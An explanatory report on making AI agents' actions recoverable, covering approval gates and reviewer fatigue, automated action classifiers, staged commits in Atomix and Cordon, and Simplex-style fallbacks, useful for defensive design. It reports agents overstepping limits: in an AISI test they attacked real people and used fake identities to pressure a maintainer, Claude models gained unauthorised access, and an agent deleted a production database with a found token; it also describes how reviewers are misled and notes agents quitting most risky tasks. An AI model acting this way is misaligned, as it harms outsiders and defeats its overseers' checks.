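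Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what fatigue would do to a gate. In the model, a reviewer judges the first *C* requests perfectly and then gets worse, so that after ℓ requests the chance of a correct judgement is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With *C* at 25, the reviewer's accuracy falls to 60% by the 45th request and is 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Sending all of them for review let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of the actions let 42% through. Past a certain point, sending more actions for review lets more dangerous ones through because the reviewer tires.

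The result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to real people. Anthropic's figures suggest instead that reviewers miss most dangerous commands even at the start. If so, sending fewer requests would help a little, but the shop would gain more from making each request easier to judge. One comparison in Yan's study also suggests that sending fewer requests helps little. When an AI model filtered out eight harmless actions, people received ten requests instead of 18, yet they approved 46.1% of the bad ones, compared with 40.3% without the filter. However, 18 requests may be too few to tire anybody.

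Fatigue can also lead people to switch the gate off, which raises *g*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions to run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Some prompts showed only a command to run a script, so the user couldn't see what the script would do. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

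People are reluctant to decide in advance, although doing so would avoid many prompts. Yan let a third group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The choices were "allow", "ask" and "never", and people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the bad requests, more than either of the other groups. The comparison is partly selective, because people who had chosen "never" for an action did not receive the request. The "never" rules blocked all 31 bad actions they covered. The shop could set a "never" rule for any email with the customer list attached, because no customer needs such an email and a tired employee might approve it.

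### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, and in Anthropic's study the classifier's block rate stayed the same regardless of session length. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code now start in auto mode by default.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the model looks at the same call again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real dangerous actions, which came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later:

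| | Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate on similar cases could be from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

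Adding the second stage makes the system miss more calls it should block, but that is justified when the classifier has to check every call, because the number wrongly blocked would fall from 85 to four per 1,000 ordinary calls. A team that checks only the eight irreversible calls among its 1,000 would expect less than one false alarm from the first pass, if the same rates applied. It could therefore skip the second stage and have a person review every call the first pass flags.

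OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. The reviewer checked 720 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In a separate test on artificial cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, the reviewer caught 90.3%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer. They also warn that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model can make a harmful request look harmless.

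OpenAI shows its reviewer the agent's visible messages and tool output. Anthropic withholds both from its reviewer, a classifier, so that neither the agent's arguments nor text from a malicious web page can sway it toward approving the action. Anthropic found that including the messages and tool output made the classifier worse at catching agents that overstepped. Without them, though, the classifier can't always determine where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

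Miss rates also depend heavily on the cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that it missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the different workload. The test dates from April, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since, so the current figure may be lower. A developer still can't assume that a miss rate from someone else's workload applies to their own. The shop's customers often write vague messages, so ambiguous cases may be common there.

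A person reviewing commands after the classifier would probably catch only some of the harmful ones it misses. Anthropic's study gives a rough estimate of how many, because the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. The classifier missed 116, and the testers had blocked only six of those. If their mistakes were unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16. Both apparently tended to miss some of the same commands, so multiplying their miss rates would make the pair look safer than it is.

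However, these testers were clicking through routine prompts, and people can do better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some plans must be rejected more for preference than for danger, but the rejections show that people read the plans. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

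A developer who relies on people to approve actions should test them, because they may not notice when their attention slips. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) first examined 12 people's everyday use of AI and found that users were often unaware of lapses in their oversight. In Yan's study, all three groups reported high levels of control, including the one that approved the most bad requests. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and regular audits of that oversight.

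The shop could run such an audit by planting harmful requests in the normal queue, with the email tool disconnected for those requests. Even if a reviewer catches all 20 planted requests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 59 in a row. The planted requests would also have to be as rare and as varied as the real ones, so the audit could take months.

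## Sandboxes and delayed release of effects

With an approval gate, a reviewer must judge an action before the agent has finished its work, and reviewers did badly when the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps. The shop could instead let the agent finish the task inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's effects from reaching anything outside it, and then review the result. If the result is bad, the shop can delete the sandbox without its customers noticing.

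While an effect exists only inside the sandbox, the shop can throw it away at any time, so the recovery window lasts as long as the sandbox stays closed. A response after 23 minutes is fast enough, and so is one on Monday morning. The deadline applies again once an effect leaves the sandbox. *Staging* means holding an effect back, or making it only in a private copy, until a person or an automated check has approved it. The *commit* is when the system releases a staged effect and makes it final.

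The risk therefore moves to the commit, where staged effects are released. A developer has to show that effects leave the sandbox only through the commit, and that the check there will stop the harmful ones. A reviewer who sees a whole task has more information than one who sees a single call, but one wrong approval then releases everything in the batch. If the shop staged a full day's work and released it with one click, a single mistake could send 200 bad emails. Releasing one customer's case at a time limits the damage from a mistake to that case.

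### The output commit problem

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make long computations survive crashes. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes systems in which many processes work together by sending each other messages. Each process regularly saves a checkpoint and restarts from it after a crash. If a process restarts from a point before it sent a message, the receiver has a message that the sender now has no record of sending. The receiver has to roll back too, which can force other processes back, and in the worst case the whole computation starts again from the beginning.

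Rolling back every process is at least possible when they all belong to the system. But Elnozahy and colleagues point out that a printer can't take back a character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has dispensed. Printing and dispensing cash are examples of what Gray called real actions. Before the system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure that it could recover the state behind that output after any later failure. This is the *output commit problem*. The output has to wait while the system saves what it needs for recovery, so a program that often deals with the outside world is often delayed.

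The survey covers failures in which a process stops, but not those in which it keeps running and does the wrong thing, as a harmful agent usually does. If the shop's agent writes an email that discloses a customer's address, saving the state behind the email makes the email recoverable but no less harmful. Before releasing an agent's output, a developer needs to know that the work behind it is complete and that the output is acceptable. Two systems from 2026, Atomix and Cordon, mainly deal with the first and second requirements respectively.

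### Atomix and the broken kettle

Most software that runs agents treats an action as final once the tool has returned an answer. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, separate running a tool from making its effect final. Suppose a customer reports a broken kettle. The support agent reserves a replacement, adds a note to a local case file, books a courier and emails the customer to say that the kettle is on its way. Atomix groups these steps into one transaction and treats each according to its class:

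- The reservation and the courier booking are *reversible*, so Atomix lets them run at once and records how to cancel them.
- The note is *bufferable*. Atomix stores the change and tells the agent that it has staged it.
- The email is *irreversible*. Atomix holds the call and tells the agent that the email is in a queue.

When the agent finishes, the orchestrator (the program that runs the agent and its tools) seals the transaction so that the agent can't add to it. If everything worked, Atomix writes the note, sends the email and accepts the two bookings as final. If the courier booking failed, Atomix cancels the reservation and discards the note and email, which have not yet taken effect.

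The commit also has to wait for earlier work on the same data. Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a marker, called a frontier, for each resource *r*, such as a customer's order. The orchestrator may raise the frontier to a number only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches the resource has finished. Let *e*(*T*) be the highest number attached to anything that transaction *T* read or changed. *T* can commit only when

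frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* touches

Suppose transaction 7 is changing the delivery address on an order while transaction 8 prepares an email that quotes the address. Transaction 8 has to wait for transaction 7. Atomix then detects that the order has changed since transaction 8 read it, aborts transaction 8 and retries it with the new address.

An agent whose call is held back gets only an acknowledgement, so it can't use the real result in its next step. If the shop's agent needs the customer's reply before it can choose a replacement, the email asking for that reply has to go out first, and the task becomes two transactions with a commit between them.

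Atomix also releases some effects before the commit, and Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can see these reversible effects. For example, other customers see that the last kettle has gone as soon as the agent reserves it. The ordinary deadline still applies to these effects. The shop could delay the reservation too, but then someone else might buy the kettle in the meantime.

### What the Atomix tests measured

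Mohammadi and colleagues ran an agent on simulated retail tasks and made its tool calls fail at random. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no duplicate or half-finished effects. A separate test used a workflow that ended by sending an email. In 500 trials, a tool failure, a timeout or another fault occurred before the commit, so the email should not have been sent.

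| Method | Clean success, 10% of calls fail | Clean success, 30% of calls fail | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 73% | 57% | 0 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 63% | 53% | 200 |
| Reserve, then confirm or cancel | 40% | 3% | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 33% | 3% | 0 |
| Compensation after a failure | 37% | 7% | 400 |
| No protection | 27% | 0% | 500 |

Two more methods scored 3% and 7% at the higher failure rate, so every method except Atomix and checkpoint replay fell to between 0 and 7%. Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by one success out of 30 (17 against 16), which could easily be due to chance, and their difference was also within the range of chance in a larger comparison with 114 runs each. The agent completed only six of ten tasks when nothing failed, so even perfect recovery would have left its score well below 100%. Mohammadi and colleagues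 chose the failure rates to stress the methods, and ordinary tools fail less often.

The methods differ more clearly in the email test. Checkpoint replay restores the agent's state and repeats calls, including some that have already sent an email. Compensation comes too late because a sent email cannot be recalled. Atomix sent none of the 500 invalid emails and all 500 valid ones in a matching test. With no failures in 500 trials, the true failure rate under the same conditions is probably below 0.74%, the upper end of the 95% interval.

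Two older methods also sent no invalid emails, so the protection comes from holding the email back and doesn't need the rest of Atomix. But both require developers to write more code for each tool, which creates more chances for mistakes. The reserve-and-confirm method takes about 50 lines per tool, and locks and rollback take about 30, compared with 17 for Atomix.

In this test, an email was "invalid" if the task behind it had failed or Atomix had abandoned that task, whether or not the email was harmful. If an agent's task is to email the customer list to a stranger and the agent completes it, Atomix will release the email. Mohammadi and colleagues tried 22 changes that were technically in order but broke a rule about what the task should do, and Atomix committed all 22. When they added their own check just before the commit, it committed none. The shop would have to put its reviewer at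 that same point, and the reviewer's miss rate would apply there as it does at any other gate.

### Three things Atomix has to trust

Atomix's guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- Every call that has an effect goes through Atomix's adapters, the pieces of code that connect it to each tool.
- The adapters describe each call correctly, including its class, the data it touches, how to recognise a repeated request and how to compensate for it.
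- The orchestrator reports earlier work as finished only when it really has finished.

The PocketOS agent would have violated the first assumption. It called the hosting provider directly, so an adapter on the usual database tool would not have intercepted the call.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested what happens when the other two fail. When some effects had the wrong class, Atomix released 17 irreversible effects in 200 trials. In the email test, giving the email tool the wrong class let out 300 of the 500 invalid emails. When the adapters described the affected data too narrowly, conflicting changes got through in 66 of 200 trials. When the orchestrator reported work as finished too early, all 200 commits happened out of order. Describing the data too broadly or reporting finished work late is safe, because it only makes transactions wait.

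The reversibility labels are probably the weakest of the three, since Sufi often disagreed with the drafts he reviewed. So the shop should again treat any tool it is unsure about as irreversible.

Even correct labels can't ensure that two irreversible effects either both happen or both don't. Suppose a transaction ends with a bank transfer and an email confirming it. Atomix releases them one after the other, so if the second keeps failing, the first has already gone out. Atomix then stops and records which effect was released so that a person can deal with it. Preventing this would require both the bank and the email service to guarantee, before either acts, that they will act, and ordinary email servers can't do that. In the shop's case, it is better to release the transfer first, because a customer with an unexplained payment is easier to help than one with a confirmation and no money.

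### Cordon checks the whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a task in which every step looks normal. A company asks its agent to diagnose an outage. The agent reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the on-call team's chat channel. The agent needs to read the logs and tell the team, but if its message draws on the part of the log that contains the key, it may be about to disclose the key.

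Cordon sits where the agent's software passes calls to tools, and gives each task three things:

- Changes to files go into *shadow state*, a private copy. The agent sees its own changes when it reads the files again, but nobody else does.
- Messages and other external actions go into an *outbox*, which records where each one is going and which earlier results it used.
- A record of dependencies links each result to the ones it came from, for example from the log to the summary and from the summary to the message.

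At the end of the task, Cordon checks all of this together against its rules. For example, the rules forbid sending anything derived from a secret to an unauthorised destination, or letting text from an untrusted source cause a change to a sensitive file. An approval covers only one action, one destination and a limited time. The task may commit only if it passes the rules, its external actions are all still in the outbox, and Cordon can still roll back its local changes. Cordon applies the permissions in force at that moment, so a permission the user withdrew while the task was running no longer counts.

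A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key itself may miss a summary that encodes or rewords the key. Cordon's record of dependencies still shows that the summary came from the log, whatever its wording.

The shop's four actions would fare as follows, assuming that drafts are local files and that the shop classes refunds as irreversible:

| Action | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft reply | Waits for the commit | Happens in the private copy |
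| Overwrite a customer record | Happens at once, with a way to restore it | Happens in the private copy, if Cordon supports the database |
| Issue a refund | Waits for the commit | Waits in the outbox |
| Send an email | Waits for the commit | Waits in the outbox |

Holding the refund solves the timing problem with the payment provider's hourly batch. No batch can take the refund while it is held, so the shop can review it for as long as it likes. Once the shop releases it, the old window of zero to 60 minutes applies again.

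### How much the 45 out of 45 is worth

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, and it intercepted the harmful effect before the commit in all of them. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as prompt filters, tool checks and ordinary sandbox policies, stopped 14, missed 26 and found five only after the effect had become final. In one workflow, a routine-looking helper command quietly changed a sensitive configuration file. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside the folder it was allowed to use but deleted far too many files.

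Chen and colleagues built the test set themselves by crossing nine kinds of defence with five kinds of risk, such as derived secrets leaving through a command and mass deletions. Cordon's rules address all five risks, so the set is a good test of whether Cordon works as designed but offers only weak evidence of how it would handle harm its designers had not thought of. Chen and colleagues also wrote their own versions of the existing defences and tested each kind on only its own five workflows. A company that combined several of these defences would probably stop more than 14 of the 45.

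Cordon sometimes intercepts an action to request approval rather than to refuse it. It made 45 approval requests when Chen and colleagues timed the same workflows with a policy of approving everything. At least part of the protection therefore depends on whoever answers these requests, and the tests don't show how well a real reviewer would do because they used fixed approval policies.

Cordon's effects on task performance and speed look acceptable. On subsets of two standard benchmarks of harmless work, the agent did about as well with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% in both cases on the other). Risky workflows took an average of 31 seconds with Cordon when every request was approved, including the wait for approval, compared with 26 seconds without it.

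Chen and colleagues also tested whether Cordon could discard what the agent had done. In 15 trials based on five prepared failures, Cordon removed every trace in a median of about four milliseconds, and the task could continue each time. Restoring files with Git in the real workspace left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of the 15 trials but failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions. Throwing away a private copy is more reliable than cleaning up the original because nobody has to list what the agent touched.

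All of this applies only to tools that Cordon can observe. If a tool is unsupported, Cordon either refuses the call or allows it and records that it crossed the boundary. A record comes too late to prevent an irreversible action, so the shop should choose refusal for those calls.

### When the boundary has an open door

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found that agents in one of its tests had been acting on real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents were supposed to solve a security exercise on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code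 accepted into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had the model developers' filters against cyberattacks switched off to measure what the models could do. The sandbox protected AISI's own systems, which the agents didn't attack, but because it allowed internet access, it didn't protect people elsewhere on the internet. AISI writes that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit the judgement as models improved.

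The incident also shows how response time grows when nobody monitors the sandbox boundary. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the response to the earliest actions took about three days. AISI had no monitor designed to follow the test as it ran, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on someone's vigilance.

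The ten runs out of 122 don't show how often agents do this in ordinary use, because the exercise was hard, a mistake in some of the instructions made it appear impossible without going out of bounds, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But clearer information may not have prevented the attacks. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), AISI later replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model would agree, when asked, that attacking was harmful, but the rate of attacks did not fall, so a developer can't rely on the agent's own restraint to keep it within bounds.

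### What a claim about the boundary must cover

A developer who claims that effects can't leave a sandbox has to consider every route out, starting with the network. The safest default is to block all outgoing connections and then allow particular ones. Cordon does this and sends permitted traffic through a program that checks the destination against a list. Developers have to choose the list carefully, because a site that the agent needs for downloads may also let it post messages or upload files. AISI gave its agents network access for downloads, and some of them used it to contact people.

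The developer should also test the block, since the settings may not be what people think they are. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration error in an outside company's test environment had connected it to the internet. Trying to reach a server owned by the tester from inside the sandbox before the test might have revealed the error.

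Both organisations have since tightened their controls. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic now blocks outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters and wants outside testers to work in hardened sandboxes with no internet access. It also wants those testers to have the model look for flaws, under close human supervision, before a test begins. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a new classifier that monitors for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI paused its riskiest security tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after adding tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, according to its report *Building a more secure environment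 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Even when the network is well controlled, an agent that finds a production credential in its sandbox can use it on any system that the credential unlocks and the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment, but the token it found also worked on the production database. The developer should therefore give the sandbox its own credentials, which work only on test copies, and search its files for any others before the agent starts.

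Effects can also escape a sandbox through storage that outlives it. If two agents share a folder, deleting one agent's sandbox leaves behind whatever it wrote there, and the other agent may already have used it. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. AISI could delete each virtual machine after its run, but the accounts were on somebody else's website. For the shop, the equivalent might be a shared notes file in which one support agent leaves instructions that the next one follows. Such notes need to go through the commit like any other effect.

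An agent can also send information out by reading, since even a request for a web page can contain a customer's details. It may learn more inside a sandbox than its owner expects, which gives it more to disclose. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent that it had placed in a sandbox with some measures to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. This changed nothing and would do no damage in a properly closed sandbox, but with one open connection the agent could have passed on the operator's identity. A developer should therefore consider what an agent could work out from the data in the sandbox, as well as the secrets deliberately put there.

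People can also carry effects out of the sandbox by acting on what they see. A reviewer does this by opening a staged file on an ordinary computer. In the AISI incident, a member of the public who suspected that an agent's code was malicious sensibly opened it in an isolated environment. A chat message can cause the same problem. Suppose the shop's agent puts a £400 refund in the outbox and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The customer spends £400 elsewhere that afternoon, and the reviewer rejects the refund that evening. Cordon counts the agent's final answer to its user as an external effect for this reason, so the shop should hold the message until it releases the refund.

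## Handing over to a trusted system and asking again

When a check blocks a refund or an email, the task stays unfinished and the customer gets no answer. If the shop does not trust the agent's proposal, it can hand the task to a *fallback*, which is a person or a simpler or better-tested system. It can also try *resampling*, which means asking the agent for another proposal before any action runs. Control engineers have studied handovers for decades, mostly in aircraft and robots, and much of what they learned about fallbacks applies to software.

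### The Simplex architecture

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how an automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to check whether its one manoeuvre would still work, whatever the cause of the dive.

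The collision system follows a design called the Simplex architecture, which has three parts:

- An *advanced controller* does the job well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. It can be a neural network or, as in the F-16, a person.
- A *fallback*, or baseline controller, does less but keeps the system safe.
- A *decision module* monitors the system and switches to the fallback when necessary.

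In the traditional version, engineers verify the fallback and the decision module but not the advanced controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for machines with learned components because nobody can yet fully verify realistic versions of them.

### The recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver can prevent the crash. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, call a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety rule at that moment. The *recoverable set* is a smaller group of admissible states, and the fallback can take over in any of them and keep the system in the set from then on. The car's state is admissible but outside the recoverable set.

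For a car at distance *d* from the wall, with speed *v* and brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, the recoverable states are those where

*d* ≥ *v*² / 2*a*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second each second, needs 25 metres to stop. If the decision module waits until the car is 24 metres from the wall, the car will hit it even if the fallback brakes perfectly. The decision module therefore has to switch to the fallback while the car is still in the recoverable set.

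Engineers rarely know exactly where the recoverable region ends. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that an overestimate is unsafe, while an underestimate makes the fallback take over when the better controller could still run safely. They reduce these early takeovers by giving a mobile robot several verified fallbacks, each with its own recoverable region.

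### Looking two checks ahead

How early to switch depends on how often the decision module checks. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, have it check every Δ seconds and look 2Δ ahead. It switches to the fallback if

Reach(*s*, \*, 2Δ) ⊄ safe set

Here *s* is the current state, and Reach is the set of all states the system could get to within 2Δ seconds. The asterisk means that the advanced controller may do anything it is capable of. The fallback must be able to keep the system inside the safe set forever, so for the car the safe set is the recoverable set.

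Suppose Δ is half a second. If the check at time 0 passes, the car will remain recoverable until time 1, whatever the advanced controller does. If the next check, at 0.5, fails, the car is still recoverable for another half second. The fallback runs at least once every half second, so it will brake in time. If the decision module had looked only half a second ahead, the first check would have guaranteed recoverability only until 0.5, and the car could have been at the edge of the set when the second check failed.

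The lookahead requires more distance. If the car can accelerate by 4 metres per second every second, in the worst case it covers 22 metres during the next second and reaches 24 metres per second, from which it needs 36 metres to stop. The fallback must therefore take over at 58 metres instead of 25. Checking every tenth of a second would reduce this to about 31 metres. As in the earlier condition, the response must fit within the recovery window, but SOTER recalculates the time left at every check.

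Desai and colleagues prove that a system that starts safe stays safe if it meets these conditions:

- The decision module runs every Δ seconds, and both controllers run at least that often.
- From any state in the safe set, the fallback keeps the system in that set.
- The decision module returns control to the advanced controller only in a stricter region, from which nothing could leave the safe set within 2Δ.

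The proof treats the advanced controller as a black box, but engineers must know the full range of its possible outputs and be able to trust the system's measurements of its own state. The checks must also finish on time, even in the worst case. In Jäger and colleagues' robot, a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average but 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case.

The requirement on the range of outputs is the hardest for a software agent to meet. A car can accelerate only so much in a second, but the PocketOS agent could delete a production database with one call. If the agent could do that within the next 2Δ seconds, and nothing could restore the data, SOTER's test would fail at every check and the fallback would stay in control. The shop would have to limit the agent's permissions for the rule to be useful. Checking each proposed action before it runs would also work better than checking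 the state of the shop's systems at intervals.

### Keeping a checked way out

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks each proposal this way without requiring a verified fallback. At each step the advanced controller proposes a command. A second program, also unverified, writes a plan that begins with that command and ends somewhere safe. The decision module simulates the plan or calculates every state it could lead to. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and runs its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module continues the plan it stored earlier.

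A plan is *permanently safe* if following it to the end, and then repeating its last command forever, never leads to an inadmissible state, whatever disturbances occur. A decision module is *correct* if it accepts only permanently safe plans. By the safety theorem, a system that starts with a permanently safe plan and has a correct decision module stays safe regardless of what the other two programs produce. This is because the remainder of a permanently safe plan is also permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan, so the system always has one stored.

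A module that rejects every new plan is also correct, but it is useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which gives conditions for the advanced controller to keep control throughout. Each of its commands must leave a way to reach safety, the planner must find a safe plan starting with the proposed command whenever one exists, and the module must accept every safe plan. Both theorems depend on an accurate model of the system. In a model of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks on their own caused a collision, while the same networks inside this architecture kept the aircraft 1,500 feet apart.

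### When stopping is unsafe

A car's fallback plan can end with pulling over and stopping, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be to circle until a person decides what to do. Software agents often can't simply stop either, so they may also need a fallback that keeps operating until a person decides.

Suppose the shop's agent is moving customer records to a new database in batches. For each batch, it copies the records, deletes the originals and then updates the website to use the new copies. If the fallback freezes the agent after the deletion but before the update, the website won't be able to find those customers. Similarly, if it freezes the agent after a card is charged but before the order is created, the customer will have paid without getting an order. The safe action then is to create the order or refund the money, so the fallback must be able to do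 at least one of these.

The shop can borrow the idea of a stored plan. Before the agent deletes batch seven, a planner writes a recovery script: copy the batch from the new database to the old one, point the website at the old one, and stop. The deletion runs only after the decision module confirms that the new copy is complete, that the fallback has permission to use it, and that the script has passed a test. If the planner can't provide a recovery script, the originals stay where they are. An email that discloses an address can never meet this requirement because the disclosure can't be undone.

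The fallback must also survive whatever the agent does, which PocketOS's ordinary backups did not.

The theorem doesn't carry over to the shop, because the plan would have to hold under every possible disturbance. Engineers can put limits on wind, but nobody can list everything staff and customers might do in the next ten minutes. For example, a customer may change their address after the deletion, so the script must protect later edits, as any other undo must. *ADMITBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI advice in industry, uses the Simplex separation between proposing and checking but acknowledges that it does not inherit the formal guarantees. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting these methods to language models an open question.

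Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, built something close to a recoverable set for agents that follow written procedures. Their program allows a tool call only if the agent could still finish the task within the rules afterwards. It also tracks duties, so an agent that has to book a trip can't declare the task finished before the booking has succeeded. The shop could add a rule that charging a card creates a duty to supply an order or a refund. But this rule doesn't help if the agent crashes after charging the card, so something else has to be ready to take over the duty. The rules are also less certain than an engineer's equations, because AI models translate them from the manual and test them on examples. Anand and colleagues say that passing these tests doesn't prove the rules capture every requirement.

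Taking over at the wrong moment can itself cause harm. The F-16 system never pulls up during aerial refuelling or landing, and its designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. They had a practical reason for this ranking, since one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off and lose its protection. In the shop, a fallback should check whether a batch is half moved before revoking the agent's access.

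Agents can also stop themselves. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks with risky gaps in the instructions. Telling the models when they must quit raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. An AI model assigned both scores. The effect varied by model. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but it quit 72% of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit. Every task was risky, so the results don't show how often these agents would abandon ordinary work. Quitting ended the task at once, which is fine before the first change but may be the worst choice halfway through a migration. The instruction is easy to add and probably worth including, but it relies on the agent's own judgement, which a decision module is supposed to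 make unnecessary.

### Asking a mentor

The fallback can also be a person. If the agent asks about everything, the shop gains little from having it, so the agent has to learn when to ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether an agent can ask less and less often without causing a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm.

In their model, the agent faces *T* situations one after another. In each, it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Let μ<sub>t</sub> be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step *t*, if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all the steps is the product

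μ<sub>1</sub> × μ<sub>2</sub> × … × μ<sub>T</sub>

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero, because a system can't make up for a catastrophe by behaving well afterwards.

Their first result is negative. In general, if the agent asks in a share of situations that falls towards zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the maximum, which means it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many kinds, so that the mentor's advice about one kind doesn't help with another. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It must guess in at least 9,000 kinds, and if half its guesses are wrong, it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Even if each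 mistake adds an average risk of only 0.0025%, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The positive result needs more assumptions:

- Advice carries over between similar situations. If μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, *y*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *y* in situation *x*, and π(*x*) is the mentor's choice there, then using the advice from *x*′ in *x* changes the chance by at most *L* times the distance between them: |μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ<sub>t</sub>(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖.
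- The mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Depending on the measure of simplicity, the situations may also have to vary somewhat at random.
- The mentor is almost always safe. The theorem holds without this, but then it promises only that the agent will be nearly as safe as an unsafe mentor.

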